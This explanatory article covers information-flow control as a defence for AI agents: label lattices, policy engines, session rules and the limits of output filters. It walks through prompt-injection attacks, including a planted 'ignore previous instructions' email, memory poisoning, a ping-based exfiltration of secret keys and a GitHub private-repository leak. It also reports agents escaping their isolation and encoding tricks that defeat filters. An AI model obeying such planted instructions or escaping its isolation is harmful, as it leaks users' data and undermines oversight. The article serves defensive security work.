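# Information-flow control as a security and governance principle for AI agents

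## What is information-flow control, and why is it proposed for AI agents?

Information-flow control is a computer security method for controlling where data may go after a program has read it. The system labels each piece of data with who may read it (its confidentiality) and whether it comes from a trusted origin (its integrity). When a program copies or combines data, the system computes the result's label from the labels of the inputs. When the program tries to release the result, such as by sending it over a network, the system checks that label against a rule and allows or refuses the release.

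The theory of information-flow control dates from the 1970s, when researchers working largely for the US military wanted one computer to hold documents at several levels of secrecy without leaking information from a higher level to a lower one. It is now proposed for AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions such as reading a file or sending an email and receiving the results. Agents often process private data alongside text written by strangers, and no known training method guarantees that the model will ignore instructions hidden in that text. Flow control limits the effects of the model's choices without making the model any better at resisting such instructions.

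### The agent loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, define agentic computing as AI models operating computer systems on people's behalf "by calling tools in a loop". A tool is any function that outside software can carry out for the model: searching a mailbox, running a shell command, paying an invoice. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, describe a loop that runs like this:

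1. The user writes a request. The application places it after a system message, in which the developer has set out standing instructions.
2. The application sends the whole conversation so far to the model, along with a description of each available tool and its parameters.
3. The model returns either an answer in plain language or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and the arguments to pass to it.
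4. If the model has requested a tool call, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and returns to step 2.
5. When the model returns a plain answer, the application shows it to the user and the loop ends.

The model only outputs text. The application controls whether a tool runs, and information-flow control checks the model's request before the application executes it.

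The loop also has a weakness in step 2. Each message has a role that identifies its source as the developer, the user, the model or a tool. But before every query, the application flattens the messages into a single string, which the model processes as one run of text.

### Prompt injection and plain mistakes

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One email in the mailbox comes from an attacker and tells the reader to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The mailbox tool returns this email like any other, and the application appends it to the conversation, so the model's next input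 contains both the user's request and the attacker's. If the model follows the attacker's request, it issues a call to send the email, and an agent loop without safeguards carries it out.

Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a fragment of query language into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers addressed this with prepared statements, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several American universities and other companies, points out that language models have no such built-in separation. Developers have tried marking off the data with delimiters and training models to respect them, but persistent attackers have kept getting past these defenses. The paper conjectures that they always will, extrapolating from repeated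 failures to protect first image classifiers and then language models, but nobody has proved it.

A clean separation might not even be desirable, because an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, which is outside text that changes the agent's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore compare prompt injection to a program that loads new code while it is running, which useful software does all the time and security engineers still find hard to police. They also explain why a high success rate is not enough for a security check. If a monitor refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows.

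These attacks have worked on real products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the stored "memories" of ChatGPT's macOS app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. The paper classifies eleven such attacks by the security principles they broke. The only failure common to all eleven is a leak along a path that a flow rule should have closed. Because the researchers picked the cases to support a thesis, the count doesn't show how common such leaks are among agent failures in general, but it does show that they recur in the attacks that security researchers consider worth writing up.

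An agent can leak data without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that models misread what the user wants or make needless tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy, and that the consequences can be much the same as those of an attack. For example, an agent asked to email a salary review to one Maria leaks the review if it picks another Maria from the address book. A defence that looks for malicious instructions misses this error because there are none to find. A rule that the review may go only to people entitled to read it blocks the email whether the cause is a mistake or an attack, because the rule depends only on the data and the recipient.

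### Whom the designs trust

A threat model states what the attacker can do and which parts of a system the defender trusts. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages and the agent's configuration as trusted, including the model, the system message and the tool descriptions. In practice, the tools' code must also be trusted, because the tools put the first labels on the data they return. "Trusted" here means that the attacker has not tampered with these parts, though the model can still make mistakes.

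The attacker can alter data that tools fetch from untrusted places and can see the effects of some tool calls, but cannot directly see what passes between the application and the model. A search of a company database returns confidential, trusted information, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted information. Outsiders may also be able to see the web search itself, since it can show up in a website's visitor statistics.

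*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the harsher assumption that the model is an untrusted component, as an operating system does with the programs it runs. The paper cites an incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI, with some of their safeguards reduced, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Under either assumption, ordinary software outside the model makes the final decision on a tool call. Under the harsher one, that software must withstand a model that is actively trying to break it, as well as one fooled by an email.

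### Permission to read and permission to pass on

Most computer security consists of access control, which determines whether a person or program may open a file or use a service. Information-flow control determines where the contents may go afterward. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, illustrate the difference with an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and deliver it to a named recipient. Once access control has allowed the assistant to read the records, it doesn't limit where their contents go. The assistant can draft the report on the company's own machines, or it can send the records to a hosted service, which gives them to another party.

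*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that exploited the same gap. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read a settings file containing secret keys and then run `ping`, a utility that checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`. When `ping` is given a computer's name, it first sends that name to a directory server, so including a secret key in the name sends the key to whoever runs the server. A coding agent might properly read the file or run `ping`, and the harm came from combining them. Narrower permissions would have helped, as the paper also argues, but an agent that can do useful work will always have some pair of permissions that an attacker can combine.

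### Origins in the 1970s

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a problem that fits AI agents rather well. A customer runs someone else's service program and gives it data to process. Even if the system blocks every unauthorised access, the program may still pass the data to the program's owner. Such a leak generally leaves no trace, whereas wrong answers would at least give the customer evidence for a complaint.

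Lampson then listed ways the service could leak the data. It could write the data to a file in its owner's directory, send the owner a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary its load on the machine so that another program could read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information. Forbidding the service to call any other program would close the routes, but Lampson judged that rule "quite impractical" and proposed a milder one, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Lampson also conceded at the outset that some programs that work unconfined will stop working under confinement.

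The military's version of the problem concerned secrecy grades. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled a computer as a set of subjects (running programs) and objects (files and other data), each with a classification and a set of need-to-know categories. They defined a compromise as access to information without the proper clearance or need to know, which still concerns only who reads what. In a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) argued for a further restriction, known as the star property. A program that can read a secret file and write to an unclassified one might copy secret information into the unclassified file, making its label false. The system must therefore forbid that combination in advance. A program may read at its own level or below and write at its own level or above, so information never moves to a lower level. Bell claimed that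 the rule also catches accidents caused by bugs or unforeseen side effects, such as the case of the two Marias.

Information-flow control can protect integrity as well as secrecy. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), in which Kenneth Biba set out the integrity model named after him, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many kinds of programs may read it, but very few people should be able to change it, because military logistics depends on it in a national emergency. A single secrecy level cannot express both rules, so the report adds a separate scale of integrity levels and reverses the secrecy rules. Under its strict policy, a program may modify only objects at or below its own integrity level and read only objects at or above it.

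The restriction on reading is meant to prevent sabotage in which an attacker who cannot write to an important file feeds bad data to a program that can. The report calls this an indirect threat. Prompt injection is a threat of this kind, where the program is an agent and the bad data is something it reads, such as an email.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the general mathematics. She objected that existing access controls checked each immediate access but did not account for the further paths that a collection of permissions opens up. Other researchers had just shown that, in a common model of access rights, it may be impossible in general to decide whether a right will eventually leak to a given program. Denning looked for restrictions that would make a system's security easy to decide, and found them in the structure of the labels.

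### Labels, order and join

Take a finite set of labels, and write x ⊑ y when data with label x may flow to a place with label y. Denning argues that this relation has to be a partial order, which means that it has three properties:

- Every label satisfies x ⊑ x, because data may stay where it is.
- If x ⊑ y and y ⊑ z, then x ⊑ z. Otherwise two permitted steps would add up to a forbidden one.
- If x ⊑ y and y ⊑ x, then x and y are the same label, because two labels that permit exactly the same flows are one too many.

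The order is "partial" because some labels are not comparable. Sandhu's 1993 tutorial on this theory, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives the example of a personnel database where salary data may not flow into a place meant for medical data, or vice versa.

Data derived from an input labelled x and an input labelled y gets the label x ⊔ y, called the join of x and y. The join is the lowest label that lies above both, so the result carries every restriction of each input. Because it is the lowest such label, any place that could receive the two inputs separately can also receive the combination. A finite set of labels with a lowest element and a join for every pair forms a lattice, the structure in Denning's title.

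Four small lattices cover most of what agent designs use.

| Labels | Data may flow | Join | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (L) and secret (H) | from L to H | secret if any input is secret | L ⊔ H = H |
| Trusted (T) and untrusted (U) | from T to U | untrusted if any input is untrusted | T ⊔ U = U |
| Set of people who may read | to the same set or a smaller one | intersection | {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C} |
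| Set of people who may have written | to the same set or a larger one | union | {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D} |

The reader sets repay a slower look, and the example is from Costa and colleagues. Anna, Ben, Carla and David work in one office. Anna, Ben and Carla may read the first document; Ben, Carla and David may read the second. An agent reads both and writes a summary. Anna must not see it, because it may disclose something from the second document, and David must not see it because of the first. That leaves the intersection:

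{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A label of {B} alone would also be safe, but it would exclude Carla unnecessarily. The join avoids this by taking the largest set contained in both. If the agent then tries to email the summary to Ben and David, the system can block the email by checking the label, without anyone reading the text, because David is not in the set.

Integrity runs the other way. Let the same two sets now stand for the people who may have written to each document. Any of the four could have put something into the text that the agent derives from them, so the sets add up:

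{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

If David is a stranger, the summary deserves no more trust than he does, however reliable the other three are. Combining data therefore shrinks the list of people who may see the result and lengthens the list of people who could have corrupted it. Both changes are restrictions, so both count as moving up the lattice. The two-level versions show the same reversal, since secret data must not reach public places, while trusted data may go anywhere and untrusted data must stay out of places reserved for trusted data.

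A system can track both properties at once by pairing the labels. Data from the company database in the threat model is labeled (T, H), trusted and secret, and web search results are labeled (U, L), untrusted and public. An agent that reads both is working with (U, H), the top of the lattice, where the company's secrets are mixed with an attacker's text. Pairing and reader sets can produce an enormous number of possible labels, since each additional person doubles the number of possible sets. Far fewer have been used in practice. Sandhu cites a lattice based on common military usage with four secrecy levels and eight project categories, which allow 1,024 labels, of which only 21 were in use. An agent that reads people's mailboxes and shared folders may well encounter messier combinations than the military did.

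Denning's paper assumes that the label of an output is the join of the labels of the inputs, whatever function combines them. The rule is the same whether a program adds two numbers, concatenates two texts or does something nobody understands. This matters a great deal for language models, because the theory requires no account of what happens inside them. Costa and colleagues apply the rule by giving a model's output, by default, the join of the labels of everything in the query.

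That caution can also block legitimate work, a problem already recognized in the 1970s. The low-water mark, one of the policies in MITRE's integrity report, lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The report found the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program that read the wrong file could inadvertently lose the ability to modify objects it needed, and the only recovery was to restart it. The agent with the project emails faces the same problem. Once it has read the attacker's message, its context is untrusted, so a rule that reserves sending email for trusted contexts will block both the theft and the summary that the user asked the agent to send to the manager.

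## How do labels decide whether a tool call may run?

Costa and colleagues add labels to the agent loop by changing what the application does before and after each tool call. Security engineers call the technique taint tracking, because a label spreads from a piece of data to whatever that data influences. The application maintains a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far in the task. By default it starts at (T, L), trusted and public, the label of the system message and the user's request. The loop then runs like this:

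1. When a message arrives, the application adds it to the conversation and joins its label into the context label.
2. The application sends the conversation to the model and gives the model's output the context label.
3. If the output is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument inherit that label.
4. A policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, compares these labels with the rule for that tool. If the call breaks the rule, the tool does not run.
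5. If the call passes, the application runs the tool. It labels the result with the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of any stored data that the tool may have read.
6. The result is a new message, so the loop returns to step 1.

In step 5, a trusted file becomes untrusted if the agent fetched it while its context was untrusted. The file's contents haven't changed, but a stranger may have influenced which file the agent opened, and someone can mislead a reader by choosing which accurate documents they see.

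The application also puts the result's label on any stored data that the tool may have changed. If an agent saves a note after reading a hostile web page, the note stays untrusted, and any agent that opens it later inherits that label. Without this rule, an attacker could remove the untrusted label from text by having the agent save it and read it back.

In the formal version of the algorithm, a failed check ends the task. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead gave the model a notice of the violation in place of the tool's result, so the agent could try something else. Microsoft has since released a version of the mechanism in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and announced the release in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

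### Why the model's output inherits every label

In an ordinary program, an analyst can often see which inputs affect a result. For example, a line that adds a price and a tax uses only those two numbers. An analyst cannot trace a language model's inputs this way, because any part of the conversation may affect any word of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls tracking labels through models an open problem and concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that the output carries all the labels of the input.

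Comparing a model's output with its inputs word by word would not reliably show which inputs influenced it. If a model reads a trusted address book and a hostile email, then outputs an address from the book, the email may have determined which address it picked. Similarly, a model can leak a secret without copying a word of any document, for example by answering "yes" when someone asks whether a confidential merger is going ahead.

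Some researchers are trying to make labels less sweeping. Costa and colleagues describe a method that estimates which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone so that it can carry fewer labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests "soft" labels that measure how much information an output carries about each source. A policy engine using soft labels would need someone to set a threshold for how much information is too much.

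### Two basic policies

When the model requests a call to a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the decision to call f has a label ℓ_f, and each argument aᵢ has a label ℓᵢ. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies.

The first applies to consequential actions, which are tool calls whose effects matter outside the agent, such as a payment. The call may run only if the decision and all the arguments are trusted:

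integrity(ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) = T

The second applies to calls that send data somewhere. Let R be the set of people who will receive an argument, and S the set of people whom its label allows to read it. The call may run only if every recipient is an allowed reader:

R ⊆ S

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls these policies "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Its version of trusted action lets the policy writer choose which arguments must be trusted. An email tool, for example, might need a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body. The choice makes no difference in the basic loop, where the model writes every argument and they all carry the context label.

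Trusted action is enough to stop the mailbox attack, but an agent that has read only trusted data can still send a salary review to the wrong Maria.

Permitted flow alone would stop that mistake and keep the user's mail from reaching the attacker's address. But a hostile email could still cause the agent to delete files, or to send a misleading message to a colleague who is allowed to read its contents. Costa and colleagues say the policy limits the effect of a prompt injection but does not prevent the injection.

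A system can require both conditions for calls that send data, or it can accept either one.

| Context | Recipients | Trusted action alone | Permitted flow alone | Both required | Either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | All allowed to read | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| Trusted | Some not allowed | Run | Block | Block | Run |
| Untrusted | All allowed to read | Block | Run | Block | Run |
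| Untrusted | Some not allowed | Block | Block | Block | Block |

Requiring both gives the strongest protection, because data reaches only people who may read it and no stranger's text has influenced the decision to send it. But as the third row shows, an agent that has read one email from outside cannot send anyone even a harmless message.

Kolluri and colleagues accept either condition for tools that send data, but still require trusted action for other consequential actions. Confidential data can then reach someone outside its reader set only when the agent's context is trusted. Costa and colleagues say that such a release can be assumed to be intentional. That assumption seems too strong, because the model may have picked the wrong recipient. Accepting either condition protects against attackers but does not catch some of the model's own mistakes.

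Microsoft's June 2026 article *Information-flow control* includes a working example of the either-condition rule for a tool that posts messages to a chat channel. If the context is trusted, the call runs. Otherwise, the policy engine fetches the channel's current member list and checks whether the message's label allows everyone on it to read the message. If so, the call runs. If not, the application asks the user for approval and lists the people who would gain access. The policy takes about twenty lines of code.

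### Calls that read and send at once

A tool may send data even if its name doesn't suggest it. Outsiders may be able to see a web search, so a careful policy treats the public as a recipient of the search. For the same reason, Microsoft suggests treating a displayed link to any host outside an approved list as a public channel.

A tool that both reads data and sends it out in one call is harder to control. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a design for a policy engine, gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and immediately emails it to an outsider. When the model requests the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so a check on the context label passes. The loop labels the result in step 5, after the email has been sent.

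Their remedy is to have each tool declare in advance the label of the data it will read. Before the call, the policy engine joins that label with the context label and checks the combined label. It checks again when the actual result comes back, because a tool may return something other than what it declared. The second check can keep the data out of the conversation, but it cannot undo an action such as sending an email. Preventing such actions depends on the first check, which is reliable only if the declaration is accurate.

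### A GitHub issue that asks for private code

Microsoft's first worked case comes from an attack on GitHub, where many programmers store code in repositories and discuss problems in posts called issues. An agent working for an employee of a company called Contoso can read the company's private repository, contoso/core. A stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from contoso/core to be added as a comment. The GitHub tools label content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private.

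| Event | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to deal with the issue | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| The agent reads the issue | (U, L) | (U, L) |
| The agent reads contoso/core | (T, H) | (U, H) |
| The agent requests a public comment | none | (U, H): the policy engine blocks the call |

The policy engine lets the agent read the private repository, even though a stranger's text may have prompted the read, because reading alone sends nothing to the stranger. It blocks the comment because the context is untrusted, which violates the first policy, and because the comment may contain data the public is not allowed to read, which violates the second.

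An agent that works only with public repositories can post a comment even though its context is untrusted, because everyone is allowed to read public data. An agent that works only with private repositories can also write back to them. Microsoft points out that both tasks therefore finish without human approval. If the policy engine required both trusted context and permitted readers, an agent could never answer a public issue after reading it. A smaller risk remains, because a hostile issue can still get the agent to post a foolish or misleading public comment.

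*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the original attack, which the security company Invariant Labs tested on demonstration repositories. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in a public repository. The agent found the planted issue, read the user's private repositories and opened a public pull request (a proposed code change) containing the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

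Nobody had tampered with the tools, and Invariant Labs argued that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by changing its server. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that needs no labels. This would have stopped the attack, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix between two public repositories, where there is nothing to leak.

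### An inbox with no attacker

In Microsoft's second case, nobody intends harm. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet authorised to see them, has emailed to ask about them. To complete the task, the agent might well answer Marco with the figures from Priya's preview.

Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the readers

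{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

A reply to Marco has the recipient set {Marco}, which is not a subset of {Alex}, so the permitted-flow policy prevents the agent from sending the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the email's readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco} and the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, so the agent could have sent the reply without asking anyone.

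The policy engine does not inspect the reply's text, so it would also block a message telling Marco that the figures are not ready to share. It would block a note thanking Priya for her figures too, because she was not a recipient of Marco's email and the note might reveal something from it. The order of reading also matters. If the agent had answered Marco's email before opening Priya's, the context readers would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply would have gone through safely.

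The outcome also depends on how a company combines the two policies. Microsoft gives only confidentiality labels for this case. If the company counted email from colleagues as trusted, the context would be trusted, and the either-condition rule would allow the agent to send Marco the figures. To catch the leak, the company would have to require every email to satisfy the permitted-flow policy or treat everything in the inbox as untrusted.

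### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two popular rules for building agents apply the same reasoning to a whole session. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent send out the private data. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote partly for people who combine tools from different makers, and no single maker can see what such a combination allows. The GitHub tools alone supplied all three ingredients.

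Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant targeted by an attacker's spam message. The designer can remove A by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it where there is no sensitive data. The designer can also restrict C by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

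An agent with A may end up with an untrusted context, and an agent with B may end up with a secret one. C gives the agent a sink, a place where data or an action leaves it. The forbidden combination is a (U, H) context with an outside recipient, the bottom row of the policy table. The rule of thumb and the either-condition rule therefore forbid much the same thing, but the rule of thumb is based on what an agent could do during the session, while the context label records what it has actually read.

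This difference makes the Rule of Two somewhat less precise than flow control. Under the Rule of Two, an agent connected to private files, the web and email needs supervision even if today's task involves only public web pages. Under flow control, the agent can send its email because its context remains public. Meta recovers some flexibility by allowing an agent to change properties during a session. For example, an agent may start by browsing the internet with no access to private data, then gain that access once the designer has switched off its ability to communicate. A context label makes this switch automatically when the first private document enters the context.

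The session rules also lack reader sets, so they apply the same way whether the reader is Priya or Marco. They offer little help with Alex's inbox, where every email may come from a trusted colleague. Meta states that satisfying its rule does not protect against the agent's own mistakes.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers changes of state as well as data theft, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk". The trusted-action policy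 handles Willison's case more directly, since it blocks a consequential action from an untrusted context whether or not the agent has read anything private.

A practical advantage of the session rules is that a person can apply them when deciding which tools to connect, without data labels or a policy engine.

### One untrusted read restricts everything that follows

The context label can only become more restrictive. After n reads with labels a₁ to aₙ, a context that started at L₀ has the label

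L₀ ⊔ a₁ ⊔ a₂ ⊔ … ⊔ aₙ

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a call fails because the context is untrusted or a recipient is not an allowed reader, reading more data cannot make it pass. Each read leaves the label unchanged, removes readers or lowers trust. With three people and two levels of trust, the label can change at most four times, by which point nobody may read the output and the context is untrusted. A long task may reach that state early and stay there.

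Reading untrusted data makes the context untrusted even if the agent didn't need the data. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user named the chat channel to use, but the agent requested a list of all channels anyway. The list contained untrusted text, so the context was untrusted from then on. The application could not rule out that the list had affected the model's later choices.

Security researchers call this gradual tightening label creep. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make agents unusable unless someone devises safe, automated rules for relaxing labels.

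Splitting the work among several agents is one possible remedy, because each agent has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without using a language model. They generated thousands of random tasks, each with up to 20 interdependent tool calls, and divided the calls among agents connected in different patterns. Some calls brought in sensitive data, and any agent that received or relayed it kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. They then measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under its label. This share shows how far labels spread, but a real policy would still allow some of those calls.

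The share of affected calls depended on how the agents were connected. In a star network, every message passes through a central agent, which soon picked up the sensitive label and passed it on. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the share of affected calls was about five percentage points higher in the star than in a network where agents could contact each other directly. The gap was wider for longer tasks.

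Labels spread less when there were more agents, and when only a few specialised agents had the sensitive tools. But the number of direct connections rises from 10 among five agents to 190 among 20, and each is another path to monitor. Even in the best arrangement Gregory and colleagues tested, labels kept spreading, because an agent that needed a sensitive result had to read it and then carried its label through every later call.

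## How does this differ from checking the agent's outputs?

Labels build up over a task because the policy engine never reads what the agent writes. An output filter instead evaluates the content of the finished text or proposed action, usually with no record of where that content came from.

### What an output filter does

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define filtering in a way that covers most designs. Let P be the set of texts that the operator permits. A filter is a function f that takes a text x and releases either x itself or a permitted substitute x′, such as a notice that the model cannot answer:

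f(x) = x if x ∈ P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise

Filters differ in how they test whether x belongs to P. Keyword and pattern rules search for fixed strings or formats, such as sixteen digits that could be a card number. A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that has learned from examples to score texts as acceptable or not. A judge is a second language model that receives the text with a set of written rules and returns a verdict. Glukhov and colleagues call pattern rules syntactic, because they check only the characters, and call classifiers and judges semantic, because they are meant to respond to meaning.

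Pattern rules take little compute and are predictable, but an attacker can evade them by rewording text without changing its meaning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends combining them with semantic detection and controls on the agent's actions.

Some filters screen tool results for planted instructions before the model reads them. An output filter runs later, after the model requests an action but before the system executes it. The policy engine runs at the same point, but it checks the text's label and destination rather than the text itself, which is what the output filter checks.

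### The same words can be a leak or a proper reply

In the example of Alex's inbox, Marco might ask how the quarter went, and the agent might draft the reply "Sales rose 4% on last year." That reply is fine if the company announced the figure this morning and the agent found it on the public website, but the same reply is a leak if the agent took the figure from Priya's confidential preview.

The words and the recipient are identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only these must treat both replies the same way and get one wrong. A better classifier would not help, because the text doesn't show which source the figure came from. The labels record that everyone may read the public figure but only Alex and Priya may read the preview, so the permitted-flow rule allows the first reply and blocks the second. Once the agent has opened both sources, the rule blocks even the harmless reply,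 but it still protects the secret. The filter can either block a harmless reply or leak the secret.

Whether a call is allowed can also depend on its destination. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that records where an agent's material came from and compares outgoing calls with those records. Its rules can allow an agent to copy a fragment into a file in an authorised workspace but forbid it from sending the same fragment to an outside server.

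Integrity raises the same problem. An account number in a payment request looks the same whether it came from the company's supplier list or a stranger's email. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, built 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action, and varied only whether one piece of information came from a source with the authority to settle the matter. Where that information competed with other evidence, the trusted and untrusted versions led to different actions in 5.4% of cases. In the rest, the action was the same, so an inspector who saw only the action could not have told which kind of source the agent had read. The models responded to written cues about authority, but untrusted evidence still influenced their actions.

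An agent can disclose sensitive information without writing any of it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who shares a page that mixes true and invented statements about someone's health, then asks an agent to tidy it by deleting whatever does not match the agent's files. The agent deletes the inventions, and the outsider learns that the remaining statements are true. A filter that examines the agent's writing misses this disclosure because the agent only deletes text.

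### One run and many runs

Computer scientists had studied a more general version of this problem long before language models. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and operating-system kernels are examples, and so are the output filter and the policy engine in an agent. A monitor sees the run in progress, but not what the program would have done with other inputs. It can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy has the form

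for every run σ that the system can produce, p(σ) holds

where p is a test that each run passes or fails on its own.

An agent's output alone doesn't show whether it leaks a secret, because the leak depends on what the agent would have said if the facts had been different. Suppose a journalist asks a company's agent whether a merger is coming, and the agent replies "No comment." If the agent gives that reply to every such question, the journalist learns nothing. But if it says "No" whenever there is no merger, the same reply reveals that a merger is coming.

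*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes trace properties, which are policies that judge each run of a program on its own, from hyperproperties, which judge the whole set of runs together. Noninterference, the property that changing protected inputs changes nothing an outside observer can see, is a hyperproperty because it compares runs. The paper gives the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that they must not depend on the secret. A second program always outputs the secret bit. Each of its runs is also a possible run of the first program, so a check that approves every run of the first, one at a time, would also approve every run of the second, even though the second always leaks the secret.

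This limit applies to label monitors as much as to filters. A label monitor gets around it by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check on a single run. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. To enforce it, a monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file yet, and refuse every message once it has. If the files hold all the secrets and messages are the only way out, the program cannot leak. The policy also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file, and in the extreme case, a policy that allows no runs at all prevents every leak. Schneider observes that all monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a policy that implies the absence of a flow but is not equivalent to it.

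The context label refines this two-state monitor. It has one state for each label and blocks messages only to the recipients whom the current label excludes. An agent that has read the merger file may not answer the journalist at all, even with "No comment", but may still discuss the merger with the board. An output filter would have to block far more to be equally strict, because it has no record of what the agent has read and so cannot single out the runs in which a harmless-looking answer might carry a secret.

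A stricter rule is safe only if it also accounts for steps the program did not take. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports such a gap in CaMeL, a system in which a model writes a small program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. In the paper's example, a program sets a public variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false if a customer's secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the second assignment never runs, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret. The program can then send a public email that depends on `rich` and reveals that the balance is high. The basic agent loop has no such variables, because everything the model writes after reading the balance carries the secret label.

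### What has been proved about filters

Glukhov and colleagues proved two results about semantic filters. One builds on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter that must stop a model from writing malware faces this problem, because malware is defined by its behaviour. The theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, but the researchers cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

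Their other result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user describes, that the recipient may know a decoding unknown to the filter, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden once encoded. Pairing some permitted texts with an equal number of forbidden ones creates a reversible encoding, so a recipient who knows the pairing can read each permitted text as its forbidden partner. The filter cannot rule this out for any text, so it must permit everything or nothing.

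The theorem shows that a filter can never be certain, but it doesn't establish how often a filter will be wrong. It also applies only if the model can reliably carry out arbitrary encodings. Glukhov and colleagues noted that the models of 2023 often made mistakes at this, but that a model with a code-running tool might not. Coding agents now routinely have such tools.

Encoding a text does not defeat flow control, because the encoded version inherits the original's label. But flow control does not help in the setting Glukhov and colleagues considered, where the user wants the forbidden text. The information comes from the model's training, the context is trusted and public, and the recipient is the person who asked, so the exchange breaks no flow rule.

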